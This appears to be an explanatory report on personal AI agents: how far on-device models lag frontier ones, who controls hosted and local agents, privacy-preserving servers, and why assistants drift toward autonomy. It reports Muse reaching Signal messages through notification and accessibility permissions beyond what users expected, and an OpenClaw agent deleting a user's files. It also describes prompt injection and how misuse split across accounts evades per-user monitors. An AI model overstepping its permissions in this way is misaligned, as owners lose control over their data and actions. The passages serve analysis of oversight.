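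The comparison favours the small models somewhat, because the frontier models saw only five examples of each task and had no special training for it. The small models' skill also depends partly on larger hardware, because a 35-billion-parameter model running on a server chip wrote their training examples. Still, the result shows that a model on a phone can match one in a data centre on a fixed task once it has been trained for that task. A personal agent's tasks are not fixed, because its owner may ask for almost anything.

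Small general models are also harder to build on than you would expect from their test scores. *Less Is More* (2026) describes an attempt to use them in a mobile game, where they had to write short hints about known words. Each reply had to be in a fixed format that the app could read. The models sometimes added stray formatting, translated labels that the app relied on, stopped halfway through a reply, or put wrong content in a valid format. The last failure is the most troublesome because a simple automatic check would not catch it.

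Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, tried 41 compressed models on an iPhone 17 Pro and got 33 to run. The fastest of the leading models answered in 0.9 seconds but scored only 27 on the firm's intelligence test. The two highest-scoring models on its list of the best trade-offs each scored 63 and took 8 and 21 seconds. Two others, both mixture-of-experts models, scored 58 and 59 and took under six seconds because they use only about a billion parameters per token. The tests limited each model to a context of 16,000 tokens, which put models that do well by reasoning at length at a disadvantage. One such model, Qwen3.5 9B, used 74.5 million tokens in one pass through the evaluation, which would take an iPhone more than two months to generate at Bonsai's speed.

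### How many months behind

The *capability lag* is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a freely available or locally runnable model matching it. Its length depends on the hardware the second model must run on and the test used to compare the two.

Epoch AI measured the lag for home computers in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (August 2025). It used the best gaming graphics card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500. Epoch calculated that the card could hold a model of up to about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits, after leaving room for the key-value cache and other software. It then plotted the scores of the best models within that limit against their release dates, did the same for the best models of any kind, and measured the average time gap between the two trend lines.

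| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro, questions across many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, in which people vote between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

Epoch summarised this as a lag of 6 to 12 months. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longest lag in the table is consistent with that warning, since it was measured from people's preferences rather than a fixed set of questions. The four measures overlap, because the combined index includes both question sets.

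Epoch assumed fairly short conversations of 8,000 tokens. It noted that the cache for a 20,000-token answer would take up about 15 GB instead of less than 7 GB. By its formula, the largest model that fits on the card would shrink from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion, so the lag is probably greater for long agentic work than for short questions.

In May 2026, Epoch AI published a second estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, which included open-weight models of any size. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better than it. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch's previous estimate, which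 covered January 2023 to October 2025.

The "not significantly better" test is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew to six months. By that stricter test, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 but not with Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025. Kimi scored 151.6, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5 and 153.5 for Gemini.

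Most of these larger open models will not run on a gaming card, let alone a phone. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025, would take up about 118 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight. The four-month figure therefore measures how soon a company or university with a server can match the frontier. Subtracting it from the 6 to 12 months for a gaming card would not show how much delay smaller hardware adds, because the two studies covered different periods and used different tests.

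Other recent estimates are mixed. In a June comparison, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a GPT-5.4 model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding and agentic tasks that had brought in most of Anthropic's revenue growth.

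*How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag by separating benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, on purpose or by accident, so the private figure is probably closer to what users experience. Epoch acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that its four-month estimate may therefore be too low.

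### The lag for phones

Measurements for phones are scarce. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated that 23 months passed between OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 and Google's release of Gemma 4 E4B, a free model that runs on a phone and that he considers equal to GPT-4o. He based the comparison on HumanEval, a single set of short programming problems, so it does not show that the phone model is as good at other tasks.

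Epoch's 2025 data allow a rough check because they include a model small enough for a phone. Hunyuan-4B, which the Chinese company Tencent released in August 2025, has about 4 billion parameters and would take up about 2 GB at 4 bits. It scored 61 on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini had eleven months earlier. On MMLU-Pro it scored 52, close to the 50 of Claude 2.1, released in November 2023. It was therefore 11 or 20 months behind, depending on the test. Part of the difference may arise because a small model can learn to reason through a science problem but has less room to store facts.

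A reasonable estimate is that a good phone trails the data centre by one to two years, though this rests on few data points. The lag should at least be longer than a gaming card's, since a phone app has less than a fifth of the card's memory. Bonsai may have shortened the lag for mathematics and coding, where the phone version scores nearly as well as a model that needs 54 GB uncompressed. Its weaker scores for tool use suggest a smaller gain for agents.

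More memory would help, but the shortage of memory chips has made it expensive. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report that the price of a 12 GB phone memory module rose from $30 in early 2025 to around $70 a year later. Phone makers that want to run larger models will probably have to rely on compression and clever use of storage for some time.

### Unreleased models and teams of agents

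All these estimates measure the lag from the date a frontier model becomes public. Epoch lists this as a second reason why its figure may be too low, since leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Its data include one such model, an AI mathematician that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026 without releasing, which has no score on the index. OpenAI also called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the public is ten months behind the company, but these estimates would show a lag of four.

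The lag is also measured between single models, while a data centre can run many copies of a model at once. An agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, and a company can assign dozens of agents to different parts of a project. If 50 agents each produce 20,000 tokens, an iPhone running Bonsai at 11 tokens a second would need about 25 hours and 15 full battery charges to produce all million tokens in sequence, even if it never slowed down to avoid overheating. Batching the agents could save some time, but each would need its own key-value cache in the same 6 GB.

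A data centre can divide the same work among many chips and finish it far sooner than a phone can. Two people with the same model weights may therefore have very different abilities if one runs them on a phone and the other on a thousand rented servers. Even data centres are struggling to keep up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

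### Why efficiency helps both sides

Better compression and training methods may not close the gap, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why. The paper examines the cost of training, which falls as chips get cheaper and methods improve. This fall has an *access effect*, which is that more people can afford to reach a given level of ability. It also has a *performance effect*, which is that everyone gets more ability from the hardware they already have, including those with the most hardware. The best-funded developers can therefore reach new levels first, while older levels spread to everyone else.

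The same reasoning applies to running a model. One-bit weights let a 27-billion-parameter model fit on a phone. If they worked equally well at every size, a server that now holds a trillion parameters in 500 GB at 4 bits could hold about 3.5 trillion in the same space. Both the phone's owner and the company with the server would have a much better model than before.

If efficiency doubles every *d* months and one developer has *R* times as much computing power as another, the developer with less reaches any given level of capability *d* × log₂ *R* months later. With a thousand times less computing power and a doubling every two months, the delay is about 20 months. Faster efficiency gains shorten the delay but don't change the ratio of computing power. If the developer with more computing power also buys more hardware, the delay grows. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital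 spending since GPT-4's release in 2023, Epoch reports, while the best iPhone's memory bandwidth rose by half in its latest generation.

The calculation leaves out that distilling a larger model, as Meta did to make Muse Glimmer, takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch. This probably helps explain why phone models trail by only a year or two despite having so much less hardware. Someone has to build the larger model first, however, so distillation can shorten the lag but can't put phone models ahead. The delay gives governments and companies some time to prepare defences before a dangerous ability becomes widespread.

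How much the remaining gap matters depends on the task. Once dictation on a phone makes almost no mistakes, a better model in a data centre adds little, and the access effect is all the owner needs. But in trading, hacking or AI research, people compete with others who may have stronger models, so an ability that would have led the field two years ago may be of little use.

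## Who controls an agent that a person carries

The owner of a downloaded model can keep it whatever its developer later decides, but there are other kinds of control over an agent, and several parties often share them. Someone holds the model's weights, and someone owns the hardware that runs it. A company or a programmer sets the agent's default behaviour, such as what it refuses to do and when it asks before acting, and can change it with an update. Someone has to give the agent permission to read an inbox or spend money. People other than the user may be able to see the data that passes through the agent, and someone may be able to cut off the service.

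The table shows who has these powers in four real cases. One is an agent run on its owner's computer with OpenClaw, which is free open-source software, and the open-weight model Muse Glimmer. The others are Apple's assistant, the hosted agents Muse and Dots, and a model that OpenAI uses internally.

| Power | OpenClaw with a local model | Apple's assistant | Muse or Dots | Model inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
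| Holding the weights | The owner has a copy | Apple, though the phone stores the small models | Meta or OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Owning the hardware | The owner | The owner for the phone, Apple and Google for the servers | Meta or OpenAI, or a cloud company they rent from | OpenAI, or a cloud company it rents from |
| Setting default behaviour | The model's developer and OpenClaw's programmers, but the owner can change it | Apple | Meta or OpenAI | OpenAI |
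| Pushing updates | The owner decides when to install them | Apple, though the owner can delay the phone's updates | Meta or OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Granting permissions | The owner | The owner, within Apple's options | The user, within the provider's options | OpenAI's staff |
| Seeing the data | The owner, and any online service the agent uses | The owner; Apple designed its servers so that its own staff cannot | The user and, technically, the provider | OpenAI's staff and monitoring systems |
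| Cutting off the service | The owner | Apple for the server features, the owner for the rest | Meta or OpenAI | OpenAI |

### An agent on the owner's own computer

The owner of an OpenClaw agent installs the software, connects accounts to it and chooses a model. If a company hosts that model, OpenClaw sends parts of the owner's messages and files to the company, which can refuse requests or close the owner's account with it. With a local model, the owner has nearly every power in the table. Nvidia, which sells the chips to run Muse Glimmer, advertises Muse Glimmer for always-on agents that process data locally.

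Even then, few owners could retrain the model to change the habits Meta gave it. Other companies can also refuse to deal with the agent. *Not a-Muse-d!*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that some banks and retailers block AI agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has warned that it will delete the accounts of people who use agents. An agent that belongs entirely to its owner may therefore be able to do less than one whose maker has agreements with those companies.

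### An agent in the provider's data centre

Each Muse user gets a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software on Meta's servers. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it holds the agent, its browser, the user's data and the credentials for any service the user connects. The phone app is only a connection to this machine, so Muse can keep working after the user closes the app.

In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, explains that the machine Muse runs on has two separate compartments. Muse works in one, where it may read a web page written to deceive it, and security programs run in the other. One of these programs, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the outside world and can allow it, block it or ask the user. Another uses separate models to inspect what goes into and comes out of the main model, partly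 to catch dangerous requests. Muse can log in to a website with a stored password that the model never sees.

The user decides what Muse may do within this system. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) gives the example of letting it read email but not send any. Muse must get the user's approval for every purchase. For other tasks, the user can let Muse take steps without asking and can choose how long that permission lasts. The user can also read a record of what Muse has done, watch it browse, and take over from it.

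Meta chooses the default settings, however. Muse connects automatically to a user's Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts if they are in the same Accounts Centre. Meta can also use people's interactions to improve its AI unless they turn that setting off. Meta says it removes names, email addresses and phone numbers from this material and leaves out private messages. Few people change default settings, so these choices probably affect more users than the detailed permissions do.

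Requiring more approvals would not necessarily give users more control. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, which is why Muse requires approval only for more sensitive actions.

A permission can also cover more than a user realises. Reuters worked with staff at the encrypted messaging service Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. It took the text from push notifications on an Android phone, and used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools on a Mac. In both cases it bypassed Meta's system for connecting apps and relied on permissions from the initial setup. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. That was true in these tests, but someone could grant access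 to notifications without knowing that it included private messages.

Apple closed the route on Macs with an update that same week, and Google said it was considering changes to Android. The maker of an operating system can therefore overrule both an agent's user and the company that built the agent. Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, according to The Straits Times, although Meta controls the model, its updates and most of its default behaviour.

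Dots have a similar design. At their launch in September, they ran on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most advanced models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that they can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, separate from the user's devices unless the user connects them. When a Dot has no task, it does background research using the apps its user has connected. In this mode, OpenAI only lets it read, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or operate a browser by itself.

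In a laboratory, one company has all the powers in the table. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its researchers train and test frontier models inside isolated virtual machines with no live internet access, and that a model must pass a safety review before employees use it for practical work. The company monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools, and it has also paused training runs. Its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Muse users have some settings and an off switch, but people outside OpenAI have neither for its internal models and may not know that those models exist.

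### How a server can keep requests from its operator

Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to a data centre, but the server has to decrypt it before a model can answer, and whoever runs the server can then usually read it. In June 2024, Apple published a way around this problem called Private Cloud Compute, which it designed so that a server could offer some of the privacy of a phone.

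Before an iPhone sends a request, it obtains an *attestation*, a statement signed by a chip in the server that contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the software running there. The phone checks for the fingerprint in a public log, which Apple can add entries to but can't remove them from without being noticed. The phone sends the request only if the fingerprint is in the log, and encrypts it so that only servers that passed the check can decrypt it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, which makes it harder to single out one person's requests.

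The server then decrypts the request, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the data. Its software has no remote login for Apple's administrators and records only a few kinds of information fixed in advance. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check that it works this way. The phone's check of the fingerprint confirms that the server is running the same software that the researchers can inspect.

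Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta (2025) describes the same kind of check against a log held by a third party, followed by encryption with a temporary key that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can access. Cloudflare hosts the log and Fastly runs the relay, according to *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*, a commentary on a private chatbot mode.

These systems reduce how much a user has to trust the operator, but the attestation is only as reliable as the chip that signs it. For Apple's own servers, Apple makes that chip, the software it attests to and the phone that checks the attestation. For requests that Apple sends to Google's data centres, privacy also depends on Nvidia's hardware and Google's physical security.

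The software may also have flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system before its launch and found several vulnerabilities that compromised its privacy. Meta has patched them all. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input left out of the fingerprint can become a vulnerability. For instance, if a setting outside the fingerprint can change what a program does, a server could pass the phone's check and still leak the request.

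The hardware protection is also incomplete. Meta acknowledges that its system does not yet encrypt the graphics chips' memory or the links between those chips, according to *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*. An attacker would probably need physical access to the servers to exploit this, but the operator, whom the design is supposed to keep out, has that access.

Private Cloud Compute also addresses only one row of the table. Even if Apple can't read a request, it still chooses which model answers, what the model refuses and how many requests each person can make.

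### Meta's private mode

Meta's staff are not supposed to look inside a user's Muse machine, but a company executive has acknowledged that they technically could, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). In September, Meta said it would introduce a Confidential VM later in the year. This would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations with Muse, with a key only the user holds.

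The private mode that Zuckerberg had promised a month earlier, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, would also prevent Meta from giving anyone else access to users' information. Zuckerberg presents privacy as a protection against government tyranny, and a company that can't decrypt its users' data can't give a government a readable copy.

This is harder to build for an agent than for a messaging service. WhatsApp's servers can pass along encrypted messages without reading them, but an agent that works while its owner sleeps has to decrypt the owner's data to use it. The server's hardware must therefore protect the data from Meta while Muse is working. Sheasha explains that Muse also sends some data out of the virtual machine for inference. Unless the main model runs on protected hardware too, Meta could read what Muse sends to the model even if it couldn't open the user's files. Private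 Processing shows that Meta can build protected inference, though summarising a few messages takes far less computing than running an agent all day.

### Alignment with each user

Zuckerberg combines this promise with his own definition of alignment, in which agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". As a contrast, he cites an unnamed leading model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He argues that people want incompatible things, so no single system could be benevolent to everyone, and each person should have an agent that serves their own aims.

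The definition has exceptions for "important legal and safety boundaries", and Meta has to draw those boundaries for Muse. Zuckerberg says that Meta's independent board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He also calls Meta a founder-controlled company, and his voting shares let him replace its directors.

He also argues that people won't adopt agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers will have solved alignment with individuals. This inference is weak because people who find an agent helpful might never notice if it slightly favoured one shop over another across hundreds of purchases. They would also be unlikely to spot a fault that appears only in rare situations. Platformer objects more broadly that Zuckerberg redefines AI safety as a question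 of who has power, when it is also unclear whether people can control the systems at all.

### Access to a system and power over it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that AI should be decentralised, agrees with Zuckerberg's goal but disputes his plan. According to Shimabukuro's survey of responses to the essay, Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system. If every personal agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, users have access but Meta keeps power over the system, an arrangement Goertzel compares to "home ownership in a company town".

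Parts of Zuckerberg's own essay support Goertzel. People who want more computing power than the free service provides would bid for it in an auction that Meta designs. Zuckerberg also expects Meta and other companies to devote some of their computing to AI that improves itself, while committing "the significant majority" to people's individual goals. The companies would decide that split, and a Muse user could not enforce it. Two people with equally good agents may be evenly matched in a dispute, but neither gains any say in how Meta uses the rest of its data centres.

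Zuckerberg can answer that competition limits what any one company can do. He wants several frontier developers whose models have different values and check one another, and he supports open-weight models. Goertzel's objection doesn't apply to someone who runs Muse Glimmer at home, because they have power over the system, but it does apply to the Muse that Meta hosts, which is the one Meta plans to bring to billions of people.

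In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar distinguish *agent advocates*, which users control, from *platform agents*, which are controlled by the companies that dominate search, communication and commerce or by firms trying to displace them. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance, make switching providers harder and further strengthen dominant companies. To make agent advocates possible, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own, common technical and safety standards, and regulation to stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

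Muse is some evidence for the concern about switching. It remembers what matters to its user, so it becomes harder to replace as it learns more. Muse can write its own connectors for services that offer a technical interface, but Meta also developed connections together with the companies that run the services. A small independent agent may struggle to get the same cooperation. Common standards would make the most difference here.

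The evidence on conflicts of interest is mixed so far. Muse contains no advertising, and Meta says it doesn't share users' conversations with its advertising systems. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, told Axios that the company was exploring ways to earn money from commerce. If Meta took a share of what people spend through Muse, it would have a reason to steer what they buy.

### Why most people may still choose a platform's agent

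Platforms can reasonably reply that most people would find running their own agent more dangerous, more expensive and more trouble. Axios reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it deleted files from her Mac. Muse runs on a separate machine, so such an accident would not affect the user's own computer unless the user had connected the two. An agent with permission to change an email account could still damage that account, wherever the agent runs.

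Meta also pays outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting security flaws in Muse, including up to $130,000 for a successful *prompt injection*, an attack in which instructions hidden in an email or web page take control of an agent. Few individuals could afford to test a home installation this way. But the Signal tests show that Muse's elaborate security did not keep it within the limits its users expected.

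The platforms' case on cost and convenience is stronger. Most people can use Muse free, and Wang said subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month help cover the computing costs of the heaviest users. Someone running Muse Glimmer needs a suitable computer, has to install the software and keep it secure, and has to leave the computer on for the agent to work overnight. People with no technical experience can use Muse by sending it a message.

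An advocate could also run on a company's servers instead of at home. The company could build it on an open-weight model, charge a subscription and let customers take their data elsewhere. Users wouldn't own the hardware, but they could leave without losing the model they were used to. For most people, this may be a more realistic form of control than maintaining a server.

### What a provider cannot see or stop

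Privacy from the provider has a drawback, as a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and its business customers made clear. Many regulated firms wanted *zero data retention*, under which Anthropic analyses each prompt and response and then discards them. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models, starting with Claude Fable 5, and began keeping the data for 30 days, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

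Anthropic's reason for storing exchanges was that the most sophisticated misuse is spread across many tasks, sessions and accounts. A filter that checks each exchange separately and keeps no record will miss the pattern. Stolen login credentials are also hard to detect this way, because each of the thief's requests looks ordinary by itself. Banks and other regulated firms accepted this argument but still couldn't use the models, because letting Anthropic store sensitive material meant reworking contracts and notifying their customers.

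Under the compromise, which Anthropic opened to eligible customers on 23 November, the records are stored in the customer's cloud account and encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated systems search them for signs of misuse across many requests. When the systems flag something, the customer's security staff read the transcripts and report to Anthropic. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Anthropic receives information about the monitoring but can't read the prompts or responses.

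This arrangement works because a bank can supervise its employees. A person with a private agent has no security department, and alerting the owner does not help if the owner is the one misusing the agent.

Filters inside the protected machine could solve part of the problem. Muse's safety models already run on each user's virtual machine, so in principle they could keep blocking dangerous requests after Meta could no longer look inside. But each set of filters would monitor only one user's activity, so an attacker could still split a job across several accounts. Meta would also find it harder to learn what the filters had missed. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who heads OpenAI's team for private AI infrastructure, calls this an open area of exploration.

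Zuckerberg's essay proposes that AI companies help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but it also promises a mode in which Meta can't see what people are doing. Meta could still help investigate anyone who left that mode off, though a careful criminal would presumably turn it on.

A provider that can't see what an agent is doing may still be able to stop it. Meta could shut down an encrypted virtual machine on its own servers, though it would need outside evidence, such as a complaint from a victim, to know which one to shut down. It could also shut down all of them, or threaten to, so encryption would not protect users from every abuse of Meta's position. If someone runs OpenClaw with Muse Glimmer at home, Meta can't read their messages or switch off the agent, even if they are using it to break into a hospital's network.

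## Why personal assistants become autonomous agents

Someone who runs an agent at home has nearly every power over it, but those powers matter less if they have told it to proceed without asking and seldom look at what it did. Long before personal agents went on sale, people were arguing about whether AI could remain a tool that waits for its owner's decision.

### The case for AI that only advises

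In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on the dangers of superintelligence. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

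The essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes a passage in which Karnofsky defines tool AIs and agent AIs by their instructions. Both first calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given the available data. A tool then describes that action, its likely effects and the alternatives to the user, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in most or all modern software. He thought even an artificial general intelligence could then stop after the calculation, and that it would be extremely useful and far safer. *Tools versus agents* gives the extreme example of an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, killing everyone and curing every disease. A tool would show both plans to a person, who would presumably choose the cures.

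This protection depends on what the person sees. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that a tool's summary may leave out a plan's worst consequence or present it in the most attractive light. People also check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it.

Nick Bostrom used finer categories in *Superintelligence* (2014). An *oracle* answers questions, a *genie* carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a *sovereign* has an open-ended mandate to pursue long-range goals in the world. In these terms, a chatbot is an oracle, an agent that books a trip on request is a genie, and an agent that manages its owner's travel all year is a very limited sovereign. Bostrom also considered a genie that would predict the results of a command and ask for confirmation before proceeding. He noted that a sovereign could have the same feature, so even an AI with a broad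 mandate could be required to get approval before acting.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services, each with a bounded task, and objected to picturing it as a single mind with its own goals. He thought that together these services could do whatever people can do, including AI research. A person would use one service to plan travel and another to prepare a tax return, and neither would need access to the rest of that person's life.

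### Why agents tend to replace tools

Gwern expects agents to win, partly for economic reasons. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about the limits of speeding up one part of a process. If a person's checks account for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. In general:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that people take

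As the AI gets faster, people take up a larger share of the time that remains, so removing them brings a larger gain.

People can also become the main source of mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players left most of the play to programs and picked from their suggestions. Gwern writes that from around 2007, games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as a mouse slip.

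Gwern also argues that agents learn better than tools. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as strong as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the human games. An agent can also do a tool's job by choosing not to act, so Gwern reasons that the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

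The economic argument gives owners a stronger reason to hand over decisions. A developer can train a model by having it act in practice tasks and then sell it only as an adviser, so the benefits of acting in training don't mean that anyone has to let it spend money afterwards. But such a model has already learned how to act. For today's personal agents, the difference between Karnofsky's tool and his agent is mostly a setting that the owner can change in seconds.

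### One trip at three levels of permission

Suppose the owner of a personal agent has to attend a conference in Lisbon. The table lists ten decisions in arranging the trip and who makes each one under three kinds of permission. It leaves out small actions, such as opening a web page, which would add dozens of approvals if the agent had to ask about them too.

| Decision | Agent asks every time | Agent asks before payments and emails | Agent has standing permission |
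|---|---|---|---|
| Start the arrangements | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| Choose the travel dates | Owner | Agent | Agent |
| Choose the flights | Owner | Agent | Agent |
| Pay for the flights | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| Choose the hotel | Owner | Agent | Agent |
| Pay for the hotel | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| Reserve a taxi from the airport | Owner | Agent | Agent |
| Reserve a table for dinner | Owner | Agent | Agent |
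| Email a colleague an invitation to dinner | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| Add everything to the calendar | Owner | Agent | Agent |
| **Decisions left to the owner** | **10** | **4** | **0** |

The standing permission might allow the agent to spend up to €900 on travel to any conference in the owner's calendar. The owner did decide to grant it, but that was months ago, and it covers every later trip.

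Approvals can take up much of the time a task needs because the owner is often busy. Suppose the agent's own work takes 20 minutes and the owner takes an average of 15 minutes to notice and answer each request. Once the owner has started the task, the agent that always asks needs nine answers and finishes in 155 minutes. The agent that asks only before payments and emails finishes in 65 minutes, and the one with standing permission finishes in 20. If a new model then works ten times as fast, the times fall to 137, 47 and 2 minutes. The new model saves 12 per cent of the time for the owner who approves everything, compared with 90 per cent for the owner who approves nothing. As models get faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time, so the remaining approvals seem more burdensome.

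Waiting for permission can also ruin the result. If an airline cancels the owner's flight at two in the morning, an agent that needs permission to pay has to wait until the owner wakes up, and by then the next flight may be full.

Counting the four decisions in the middle column overstates the owner's control. When the agent asks to pay for a flight, it has already chosen which one, and the owner may never learn that another flight left two hours later for half the price. Armstrong's objection applies here on a small scale.

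An agent can go further and propose tasks itself, for instance by noticing that its owner goes to Lisbon every spring and offering to book early. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled et al., 2025) describes three levels of autonomy. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that someone has set, one at the middle level adapts to changes in its surroundings, and one at the highest develops its own objectives. The paper argues that AI at the highest level must never operate without responsible human oversight. An agent that rebooks a cancelled flight is at the middle level. One that suggests trips is approaching the highest, though its owner can still decline. The read-only research that Dots do between tasks is a cautious step toward the highest level.

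### How often people let agents proceed

The best data on how often users approve an agent's actions come from programmers. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action. Users approved 93 per cent of these requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. The figure can't show whether they read the requests and agreed with them or clicked by reflex. Anthropic has since introduced an Auto Mode that reduces the number of requests.

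Anthropic also studied millions of interactions with its models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among people with 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as growing trust, but adds that some users may simply be changing the default to suit themselves as they get to know the product (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, The Greek Courier, 2026). Part of the rise may also be because people who disliked working with an agent had probably given up long before their 750th session.

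Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions kept some form of approval. These users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, according to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study. They seem to approve less in advance and step in when they see something wrong. This is still supervision, but it requires someone to watch the work, and the owner of an agent running overnight is not watching.

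The agent's median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that people were gradually giving existing models more to do. The Decoder reported in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* that Anthropic calls models' unused ability a "deployment overhang".

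Agents can now run for much longer. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, from Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system boots on a laptop. The subagents divided up the work, like Drexler's services, but a general agent directed them all towards one large goal.

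Programmers may be unusually willing to let an agent act without approval, because they can test code before anyone relies on it and restore an earlier version if it fails. The owner of a personal agent can't take back an email that a colleague has read. The figures for Claude Code therefore probably overstate how quickly people will stop approving what an agent does with their money and messages.

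### How long a task an agent can finish

Wider permissions are only useful if agents can complete longer tasks. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed measuring this ability with a *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same ones. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, meaning the time a skilled person needs. The horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent.

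The best models' horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, reaching around 50 minutes in early 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, by the end of summer 2027.

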